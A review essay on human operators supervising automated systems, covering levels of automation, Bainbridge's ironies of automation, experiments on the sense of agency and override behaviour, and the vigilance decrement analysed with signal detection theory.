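# Human agency and the sense of control in high-stakes automated decisions: effects on operator vigilance and override behaviour

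## What is left for the operator when a machine decides

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, the operator, watches it and can step in. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do power station and refinery operators, and drivers when their cars steer themselves. A judge who reads a computed risk score before setting bail is in a similar position, as is a doctor looking at a scan that software has already marked, though in these cases the machine only advises. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have worried since at least the early 1980s that an operator who mostly watches may stop feeling in control and stop paying close attention, and may then step in too late, or when nothing is wrong.

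*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which volunteers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervised an aircraft on a planned route. After a short interval, another aircraft appeared on the route, circled in red on the display. In the least automated setting, the volunteer chose a new heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command, and a moment later the screen showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. In the most automated setting, the red circle, light, sound and final message were the same, and a successful manoeuvre still put the aircraft on a safe heading. But the machine chose the heading, dialled it in and engaged it, while the volunteer only watched.

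The experiment also had two intermediate settings. In one, the machine proposed a heading, and the volunteer dialled it in and engaged it. In the other, the machine also set the heading, and the volunteer only pressed a button to engage it. Nothing happened until the volunteer pressed the button, so they formally had the final say on every manoeuvre. But when the machine was right, they could get the same result by pressing it without looking at the screen.

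### Stages and levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between operator and machine comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree, called the level of automation. An older scale (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) has ten levels. At the lowest the person gets no help, and at the highest the machine acts without involving the person. The middle levels matter most for oversight. At one, the machine acts only if the person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the level above that it acts and then informs the person.

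Real systems move up this scale step by step. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, controls high-altitude traffic from a centre at Maastricht. According to its *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's present aids only detect conflicts. The planned system would also work out solutions, propose the best ones to the controller and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, execute them itself. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of slides from the same centre, Hendrickx shows some wariness about where this can lead. Using self-driving cars as a comparison, he describes a stage in which operators monitor highly automated decisions as "developed without a sufficient consideration of operator needs".

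An operator's role can shrink without anyone deciding to remove the operator. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), by researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht centre, describes how this happens in air traffic control. Designers automate one function at a time, so the work becomes serial, with the computer proposing and the controller checking. As the computer takes over more functions, the controller has less to do until a critical situation exceeds what the machine can handle. Meanwhile, legal and certification barriers keep ultimate responsibility with the controller. The same mismatch between work and responsibility arises outside air traffic control. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* recommends particular care over semi-automated systems in which the person supervising the task is responsible for its failures.

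A level of automation describes the machine's share of the work, but it is a poor guide to what the operator does, since two people using the same software and controls may do quite different jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on these levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real-life observation is "frustrating".

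### Four conditions for taking part

An operator participates meaningfully in an automated decision when they have the information, time, skill and authority to change it, and use them as part of their work. An override button can give them the authority, but not the information, time or skill.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, draw on cybernetics and control theory to reach a similar list. They say that being in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and that control can fail when there is too little time to react. They also require the ability to set and revise goals, which most operators have never had, with or without automation. An air traffic controller, for example, does not choose how far apart aircraft must stay.

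Information is the easiest condition to overlook, because a monitoring operator usually has plenty of data on the screen. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that working operators keep in mind predictions and decisions about what the plant will do next, rather than raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system has had no time to build this picture and must act on minimal information. Automation can also hide a fault such as a slow leak, because the control system compensates for it and holds the readings steady until it no longer can.

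Operators need time to check a machine's decision, and that time is hard to provide. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* points out that checking whether the computer's solution is feasible may take a controller as long as finding one, or longer. If a manager uses the labour saved by automation to give each controller more aircraft, the extra work takes up the time needed for checking, even though the controller still has an override button. Bainbridge thought human takeover could not deal with failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in a nuclear reactor. She argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

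Skill fades without practice, whatever the reason. Air traffic controllers reported that their skills eroded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had little traffic to handle. Using a new tool also requires new skills. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration began using SMART, an AI system that predicts traffic flows, in the Washington area. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress wrote in October that they had seen no safety evaluation of SMART and knew of no effort to train staff to use it, though this does not prove there was no training. The agency extended SMART to the whole country on 10 November. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, the system makes scheduling recommendations and does not manage aircraft in flight, and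 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has emphasised that controllers remain in charge. That assurance does not address the lawmakers' concern about training.

Operators can have less authority than their controls suggest. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes a video game in which people steered a semi-automated robot around obstacles while the experimenters set the operator's level of authority at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. At 30 per cent, the operator's controls still work, but the robot has most of the authority. In workplaces, the limits are usually social. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She uses the example to show how much people's skill matters to them, but it also shows that the operators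 had a working switch they did not feel free to use in front of a manager.

### Wrong overrides and missed overrides

An automated output is either correct or incorrect, and the operator either accepts it or overrides it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Correct acceptance | Wrong override |
| **Output incorrect** | Missed override | Justified override |

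If an alarm stays silent during a fault and the operator assumes that all is well, this counts as a missed override, because silence is treated here as an output. A justified override does not guarantee a good result, since an operator can be right to reject the machine's answer and then replace it with a worse one.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, named the habits behind the two errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly and so miss overrides. Disuse is neglecting automation, and a common cause is frequent false alarms. They say these often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold didn't account for how rare the real event is.

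The same arithmetic applies to people who review a machine's decisions. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the 100 but also overrides 5 per cent of the correct outputs, so there are 20 missed overrides and 495 wrong ones. Management worries about the 20 and tells the reviewer to be more suspicious. The reviewer now catches 90 but overrides 10 per cent of the correct outputs, so there are 10 fewer missed overrides and 495 more wrong ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed override does at least about fifty times as much harm as a wrong one, which may well be so if a miss means a mid-air collision. Telling the reviewer to trust the machine more would lead to fewer wrong overrides but more missed ones.

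Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for judgments like these, separates how readily a person calls an output wrong from how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Instructions, warnings and penalties mostly affect how readily operators call outputs wrong, so they reduce either the number of wrong outputs accepted or the number of right ones rejected, but increase the other. To reduce both, operators have to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which takes information, time and skill.

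### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to take away those things. In her account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and after doing enough of it they are also bad at taking over.

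One task left to the operator is monitoring. Citing early vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Monitoring therefore has to be automated with an alarm, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her more serious objection is that monitoring is logically "an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see why human judgment should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decision.

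The objection is strongest when the operator has only the information the computer has. A doctor who can examine the patient or a pilot who can look out of the window has another source of evidence and can sometimes catch an error without redoing the computer's calculation.

An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner when taking over, and cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than they would in ordinary running. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once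 run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have anything to do.

In her paper, she argues from some studies and anecdotes, and the studies don't all support the same conclusion. In one, a person flying by hand did better than an autopilot arrangement on a single control loop but worse in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot had freed them to think. So automation can increase an operator's attention as well as reduce it. But four decades later, the Delft and Maastricht researchers consider the ironies largely unresolved.

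### The proposed causal chain

According to one proposal, automation reduces the operator's participation in the decision, which makes the operator feel less in control. The operator then pays less attention and suffers more strain, and as a result overrides late, fails to override when needed, or overrides when the machine was right.

The middle of this chain is contentious. The out-of-the-loop problem is the slow or poor performance of people who must resume control after a period of monitoring. Researchers had already attributed it to fading vigilance, complacency about reliable machines, and the loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). In the review that describes the robot game, Berberian and colleagues accept that all of these play a part but think they have masked an earlier question of what separates a person who is acting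 from one who is looking on. They suggest the answer lies in the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome through one's own action. They present this as a belief worth investigating, and the later paper *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* also treats it as a proposed cause.

A heavily automated job may not have to be stressful. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study of control rooms in which operators had less stress and better health where the process was highly controllable. It made no difference whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic systems.

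A simpler alternative to this whole chain is that losing participation might directly damage attention and skill, with the feeling of control declining alongside as a symptom. Giving operators a button to press may improve their overrides if the feeling matters in its own right, but if it is only a symptom, the button will make them feel more in control without helping them catch more errors. Telling these explanations apart requires studies that measure performance as well as feelings. In their simulator experiment, Berberian and colleagues left to future research whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance.

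## How automation changes the sense of control

In the first step of the proposed causal chain, operators participate less and therefore feel less agency. To test this, researchers have to measure the feeling itself rather than infer it from how much of the work a machine has taken over, because people can be wrong about their own agency. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, points out that a person can feel they did something they did not do, or do something and feel no responsibility for the result. Researchers disagree about how to measure the feeling.

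### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known account of the sense of control is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to move, it also sends a copy to an internal model that predicts the movement's effects. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensory feedback. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event, and the bigger the mismatch, the weaker the feeling. An operator who turns a dial and sees the needle move as expected feels in control of the needle. If an automatic system adds its own correction, the needle ends up somewhere the operator didn't expect and the feeling weakens.

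Haggard accepts that prediction matters, but points out that a perfect match between predicted and actual outcomes leaves no error signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. People also infer afterwards that they caused something, much as they would infer the cause of any other event.

Part of the sense of control seems to arise before an action has any effect. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review evidence that people feel more in control when they find it easy to choose an action and when they have more actions to choose from. A good suggestion from an automated system may therefore strengthen the feeling by making the choice easier, while a system that makes the choice itself removes this source of the feeling.

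Other cues come from the situation. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements because they heard instructions describing each movement just before it happened. They had sent no motor command, so they had no prediction of the kind the comparator model requires. Wen and colleagues put most weight on whether people reach their goal. In a car that shares the steering, the driver's detailed predictions will rarely match the car's motion, and whether the car goes where the driver intended may matter more. According to cue-integration theory, the brain combines all these cues and gives most weight to whichever is most reliable at the time.

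### Ratings and intentional binding

Self-ratings are a flawed measure of the sense of agency. Haggard notes that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. Wen and colleagues add that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. This is likely to affect studies of automation, where the conditions are hard to miss.

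Many researchers therefore prefer intentional binding, the shortening of the felt time between a voluntary action and its effect. In the original procedure, a person watches a rotating clock hand, presses a key at a moment of their choosing and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then report where the clock hand was when they pressed the key, or when they heard the tone. People place the press slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when either occurs alone. The shortening disappeared when the movement was passive, so Haggard and others took it as a sign of agency.

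The clock method also gives evidence about where the feeling of control comes from. Haggard describes an experiment that varied how often a keypress produced a tone. When tones were likely, people judged their keypress to be later than it was even on trials where no tone came, so they must have been predicting it. When tones were less likely, the shift appeared only if a tone came, so the tone had changed how they perceived the keypress before it.

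A simpler version asks people to estimate or reproduce the whole interval between the action and its effect, and researchers treat a shorter answer as more binding. Wen and colleagues warn that binding measurements are noisy and need many trials, and that the simpler version cannot separate the shift in the perceived time of the action from the shift in the perceived time of the effect. All the binding experiments on automation described below use this version.

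### The ONERA flight experiment

Berberian and colleagues used both measures in the ONERA simulator. Their volunteers were thirteen people from the laboratory with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each worked through the four automation settings in random order, with nine conflicts in each. After every conflict, they estimated the time between the keypress that engaged the new heading and the message showing whether it had worked. The researchers told them the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds, but used only 750, 1,500 and 2,250. After each setting, the volunteers rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

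With each step up in automation, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell. In the middle settings, the volunteers still pressed the same button and waited for the same message, but the wait seemed longer when the machine had chosen the heading than when the volunteer had, and longer still when the machine had also dialled it in. What people did before pressing the button therefore affected their sense of control, and merely approving the machine's work did not preserve it.

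At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues doubt that the delay was already too short to seem any shorter, since earlier studies treated 750 milliseconds as long. They suggest that binding happens within a window of time that depends on the task and on the delays people are used to. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

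The two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84 within each person. This is limited evidence, because each person's correlation rests on only four points, one per setting, and anything that rises steadily with automation will correlate strongly with anything that falls steadily with it. The ratings could also be accurate, since the volunteers had done less. In the fully automatic setting there was no keypress, so the volunteers timed the interval from the green light and sound instead. Comparing that setting with the others therefore can't separate the effect of losing control from the effect of not making a movement.

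### Prompts, defaults and partial choices

A machine may take over only part of a decision, such as when to act. *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports an online experiment with 180 people that measured binding, the tendency to perceive a shorter interval between an action and its effect when one feels in control. A keypress produced a tone 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and participants then reproduced the interval. Some pressed the key whenever they liked, some pressed it after the computer alerted them, and the rest watched the computer trigger the tone. On average, those who acted freely made the interval 29 milliseconds too short, those who were prompted made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who only watched made it 84 milliseconds too long. These differences are small relative to the standard deviation of nearly 400 milliseconds,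 but a prompt alone was enough to reduce binding.

The participants also had to hold either two or eight letters in memory. The heavier load affected only people acting on a prompt, whose average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. In a companion experiment with delays of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) found the most binding when both automation and workload were low.

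In a later experiment, published in 2023, Zanatto's team separated the choices of what to do, whether to do it and when. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports that people felt less agency when they lost the choice of what to do or whether to do it, but losing the choice of when had no significant effect.

Chen and Zhang built on this by having 43 students play a computer game about inflating balloons. After each balloon, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the inflation.

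| How the inflation started | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Student chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
| Machine chose the key, student chose the moment | 4.58 |
| Machine chose the key and the moment, student pressed | 4.10 |
| Balloon started by itself | 3.77 |

Here, students for whom the machine chose when to press did give lower ratings, by about half a point. But the balloon started anyway if they didn't press within two seconds, so they had also lost some of their choice over whether to start it. An operator with limited time to veto a machine's action is in much the same position.

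### Does binding measure agency?

Some psychologists think that binding has little to do with agency. People may perceive any two events they take to be cause and effect as closer together in time, including a key press and the tone it produces. A member of the team that tested this idea calls it causal binding in a blog post, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) had people press a key in virtual reality or watch a recorded press that matched it in space and time. The interval before the tone seemed to shrink by the same amount in both cases. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) presents a mathematical version of the argument, in which judging that one event caused the other is enough to produce binding, whether or not the person intended anything.

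Many older experiments compared people who pressed a key with people who only watched. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, pointed out that this comparison is flawed because moving the body can itself change how long an interval seems. They first repeated the comparison with 40 people and got the usual result. People underestimated the interval by 149 milliseconds when their keypress changed a shape's colour, and by 79 milliseconds when they watched a shape appear and then change colour.

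In their next experiment, everyone pressed a key. In one condition, the keypress turned a white shape yellow. In the other, the shape was already changing colour at random, so its last change after the keypress looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible in the first condition but not in the second, yet the underestimates were nearly the same, at 131 and 143 milliseconds. A follow-up analysis found the data about seven times more likely with no effect than with one of the size earlier studies had reported.

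This result is also hard to explain with the causal account, since people who think a colour change would have happened anyway don't think they caused it. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest a more basic explanation, that people perceive any events that seem to belong together as closer together in time.

Defenders of binding reasonably reply that agency can be a special case of causation. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020), people aged six and over perceived a shorter delay when an experimenter caused the effect than when the two events were unrelated, and the shortest when they caused it themselves. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, pooled 75 published studies and found that binding was stronger for more voluntary actions, though the shift in the effect also depended on the delay, which sense perceived the effect and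 whether it was pleasant. Critics can accept much of this. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* allows that some experiments find an effect of intention but calls it rather small.

The pooled studies measured shifts in the action and the effect separately, as the clock method does, so they only indirectly support the interval estimates used in automation research. Binding may also be a less reliable measure of agency when people work with machines. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, had people press a physically coupled button together with another person or with a computer. People who reported more agency also showed more binding when paired with a person, but not when paired with a computer.

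The volunteers still pressed a key in ONERA's middle settings, so a missing movement cannot explain their longer estimates there. They may have felt less agency, or the keypress and the message may no longer have seemed like parts of the same task once the machine had done the rest. In either case, the estimates would reflect how much the volunteers took part, but only the ratings directly measure what they felt.

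### Assistance that makes people feel more in control

Partial automation can increase people's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that drifted unpredictably across a screen. They were not told that the computer was removing a percentage of their tracking error. When it removed 33 per cent, they felt more in control than when they did everything themselves. Their sense of control then levelled off, and at 80, 85 and 90 per cent it was not significantly different from full manual control. It fell below that only at 95 and 100 per cent, even though people thought they were performing better and better.

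The proposed explanation is cue integration. People could not see where the cursor would have gone without help, so when the help was moderate they had no clear evidence that the good result was not their own doing. At 95 per cent help, the gap between their hand movements and the cursor's was too large to miss.

This result is hard to compare with the flight experiment, in which the machine openly took over whole steps of the job. Here people kept steering throughout, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. Secrecy is not the whole explanation, since an earlier experiment found that assistance raised people's sense of control even when they knew about it. The result does not establish 90 per cent as a safe limit for automation in general. The researchers expect the turning point to vary with the task, and suggest that it might come later on a tanker,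 which responds so slowly that its crew cannot easily predict the result of a command.

People can also feel in control when they have none. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, asked 27 adults to press a key to stop a moving circle and warned them that it would sometimes stop regardless of what they did. It did so three times out of four. When the machine stopped the circle, people felt more responsible if there was a visible target for it to stop in, or if it slowed down gradually instead of stopping abruptly. When people had stopped the circle themselves, the same features made them feel less responsible. With both features present, the ratings for real and illusory control did not differ significantly. So a designer could improve an operator's ratings without giving the operator any more control. Pagliari and colleagues think such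 illusions may help to keep operators engaged, but they acknowledge the ethical problem.

### Reliable machines, false alarms and misses

Experiments disagree on whether a more reliable machine makes an operator feel more or less in control. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, showed people a cloud of dots drifting left or right, which they had to avoid by pressing an arrow key. On some trials they chose the arrow, and on others they had to press the one the machine had picked. The researchers varied how often the machine was right, and on half the trials it displayed its confidence. A sound followed each press, and people estimated the delay between the two.

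Among the 34 people analysed, binding was strongest with the least reliable machine. They underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with that machine and by 127 milliseconds with the most reliable one. Reliability mattered only when the machine displayed its confidence, when the figures were 184 and 121 milliseconds. Without that display, people showed more binding when the machine chose for them than when they chose for themselves, the opposite of what we would expect from the flight experiment.

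Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that people put more effort into the task when the machine is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. They did not ask for agency ratings because these might have influenced later answers about how acceptable the machine was. They suggest that those later answers are closer to the felt experience of control, and people found the most reliable machine the most acceptable. The experiment therefore does not establish that unreliable machines make operators feel more in control.

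Chen and Zhang did collect ratings of control, which showed the opposite pattern. In another balloon experiment, 51 students received a warning partway through the inflation on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of balloons, and knew beforehand which rate applied. They felt more in control when the warning was more reliable, with average ratings of 3.91, 3.72 and 3.46 respectively.

Chen and Zhang attribute the disagreement to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is silence when something is. Suppose two monitoring systems each make ten errors a month, one only false alarms and the other only misses. The first system's operator learns to check every warning but can relax while the system is quiet, whereas the second system's operator can never relax. Chen and Zhang suggest that false alarms make people work harder to compensate, which may strengthen their sense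 of agency, while misses weaken it by making events harder to predict.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain this disagreement. Chen and Zhang did vary misses. They describe the earlier study as varying false alarms, but its machine had to pick left or right every time, so it could be wrong but could not raise a false alarm or miss anything.

A likelier explanation is that one study measured binding and the other used ratings. The balloon warning also gave people real information, because it came when the balloon was between 45 and 55 per cent of the way to bursting. If it appeared at the 25th pump, the balloon would burst between about the 45th and the 56th, so a student who understood this could keep pumping to about the 45th with little danger. Students who got more warnings had more actual control over their winnings, so it is unsurprising that they felt more in control.

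### Felt control and risk-taking

Chen and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether feeling in control changes what people do. In their balloon game, each pump adds a little money, but a balloon that bursts pays nothing, so players who pump more before stopping are taking more risk. In the first experiment, 55 students either pumped by hand or let the computer pump until they told it to stop. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer.

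The students were probably too cautious to begin with and automation made them more so. These balloons burst at random between the 2nd and the 45th pump. If every point in that range was equally likely, a player would earn most on average by stopping at 22 or 23. Both averages are below that, though they leave out the balloons that burst.

The experiment that varied who started the inflation found smaller differences. Students averaged 20.5 pumps when the balloon started by itself, 21.2 when the machine chose the key and the moment, and 21.7 when it chose only the key. When students chose both, they felt most in control, but their pumping did not differ significantly from any other condition. In every condition, students decided when to stop, the only decision that carried any risk.

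Chen and Zhang then used a mediation analysis to test whether automation reduced risk-taking by reducing the sense of agency. The indirect effect is how much automation changes the agency ratings, multiplied by how much the number of pumps varies with those ratings at a given level of automation. It was −0.44 pumps per step of automation, and no significant direct effect remained, which Chen and Zhang call complete mediation. For the reliability of the warnings, the indirect effect was 0.55 pumps and the direct effect 2.14, so the sense of agency accounted for only about a fifth of the total effect.

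These figures do not establish that felt control caused the risk-taking. Chen and Zhang randomly assigned only the level of automation, so the link between felt control and risk-taking is a correlation. The students also gave their rating after each balloon, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just pumped a balloon a long way and kept the money may feel in control because of that. The analysis also pooled every unburst balloon from every student, so if bolder students tend to give higher ratings, that alone would produce some of the correlation.

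Better evidence would come from changing people's sense of control without changing the automation. Chen and Zhang describe two earlier studies that tried this by delaying feedback in the balloon game. In both, people took more risks when the feedback was immediate, but in one of them this was true even though people hadn't noticed any delay. Chen and Zhang take this to mean that agency can work unconsciously. It could equally mean that prompt feedback encourages people to keep pumping, however much control they feel.

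### From short tasks to an operator's shift

Almost all of these participants were students or other volunteers doing tasks they had just learned. The balloon and tracking experiments took half an hour or less. Vantrepotte and colleagues ran two-hour sessions, but their participants had to respond every few seconds, so none of the participants had to keep watch through a long, quiet period in case something went wrong.

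Experience might change the results in either direction. A trained pilot can better predict how an aircraft will respond and may notice sooner when the machine does something else. But a pilot may see supervising the autopilot as a way of flying, and feel in control of a manoeuvre that a beginner would attribute to the machine. Pagliari and colleagues cite earlier work in which automation reduced pilots' sense of control, but the experiments that vary automation step by step have not used pilots.

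None of the experiments measured whether people with a stronger sense of agency are better at telling the machine's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. The dot-cloud task came closest. When people chose their own arrow, they were right 78 per cent of the time with the least reliable machine and 83 per cent with the most reliable. Their binding was weakest with the most reliable machine, so the higher accuracy probably came from its better advice. When the machine chose, people noticed its mistakes to some extent, rating their agreement at 4.9 out of 8 with the least reliable machine and 6.3 with the most reliable, but they had to press the arrow it picked whether they agreed or not.

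## Why attention declines during passive monitoring, and whether choice helps

People's attention declines during long periods of monitoring, whether or not a machine has taken a decision away from them. In the proposed causal chain, operators pay less attention because they feel less in control. Anyone who attributes inattention to a lost sense of control has to separate that effect from the ordinary decline.

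### Mackworth's radar watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* how he examined the operators' working conditions and recreated them in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand move round a plain white background in regular steps and had to report each time it made an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, the proportion they caught dropped steeply in the first half hour and then fell more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

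*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field from Dalhousie University in Canada, reports that the performance of Mackworth's observers declined less, or not at all, when they had a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. If a telephone call was enough to restore performance, tired eyes alone can't explain the decline.

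*An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding. It attributes much of the continuing interest in vigilance to automation, which has turned many active jobs into watching. But Mackworth's curve is an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely and that some experiments find no decline at all.

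### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory can help show whether people who report fewer signals have become worse at spotting them or just less willing to respond.

In the theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some signals look weaker than some non-signals. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer decides to respond. Its usual measure, c, is the distance of that point above the midpoint between the two averages, so a higher c means a more reluctant observer. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals reported):

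d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero.

The imaginary reviewer caught 80 per cent of a system's wrong outputs and overrode 5 per cent of its correct ones. Suppose after some hours the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and overrides 2 per cent of the correct ones.

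| | Early in the shift | Late in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 80% (z = 0.842) | 60% (z = 0.253) |
| **False-alarm rate** | 5% (z = −1.645) | 2% (z = −2.054) |
| **Sensitivity, d′** | 2.49 | 2.31 |
| **Criterion, c** | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The reviewer has become slightly worse at spotting wrong outputs and much less willing to override. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate would still have fallen to about 63 per cent. If only sensitivity had changed, the hit rate would have fallen to about 77 per cent and the false-alarm rate would have risen to 6 per cent. The false-alarm rate therefore helps to distinguish the two changes, since it rises when people lose sensitivity and falls when they become more reluctant to override.

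If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the tired reviewer misses 40 needed overrides instead of 20, but makes 198 wrong overrides instead of 495. Total errors fall by more than half, but the change still does harm overall if a missed override is at least about fifteen times as bad as a wrong one.

Almost as soon as researchers began measuring both criterion and sensitivity, they disagreed about which change causes the vigilance decrement. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers adopted a stricter criterion over time, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. According to the Dalhousie history, Broadbent and Gregory's observers did not show the decline in detections that the two teams were trying to explain. One early proposal was that the criterion matters more when events come slowly and sensitivity more when they come fast.

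The difficulty arises partly because people in vigilance experiments give very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a false-alarm rate near zero can hardly fall further, so a growing reluctance to report signals lowers only the hit rate and looks like a loss of sensitivity. If hits fell from 80 to 60 per cent while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, calculated sensitivity (d′) would drop by 0.59, even if the person could still see the signals as well as before.

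People may also stop looking, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. Suppose the reviewer's judgment and criterion stay the same, but the reviewer pays no attention to a quarter of the outputs and accepts them automatically. Hits would fall to 60 per cent and false alarms to 3.75 per cent. The formulas would give a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 0.76, so the reviewer would seem less sensitive and more reluctant to reject outputs, although neither was true for the outputs they examined.

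Researchers identify these lapses by varying how obvious the signal is. Someone who misses even the most obvious signals was probably not paying attention. A stricter criterion mainly affects borderline cases, and lower sensitivity makes the boundary between signal and non-signal less sharp. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021) reports an online experiment that used this method to compare the first and last four minutes of a watch. It found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) got much the same result in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*.

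The same researchers worked on both experiments, but *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people doing a different task, also points to lapses of attention and a shift in response criterion. Although some loss of sensitivity may be real, the best current evidence is that people who monitor for a long time mostly look less and respond less readily.

### Depleted resources, boredom and failing control

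Psychologists also disagree about why people look less and respond less readily. According to the resource-depletion theory, monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. In underload theories, monotony leads people to do the task mindlessly or think about something else. In the resource-control theory, the supply of attention stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen goal, weakens.

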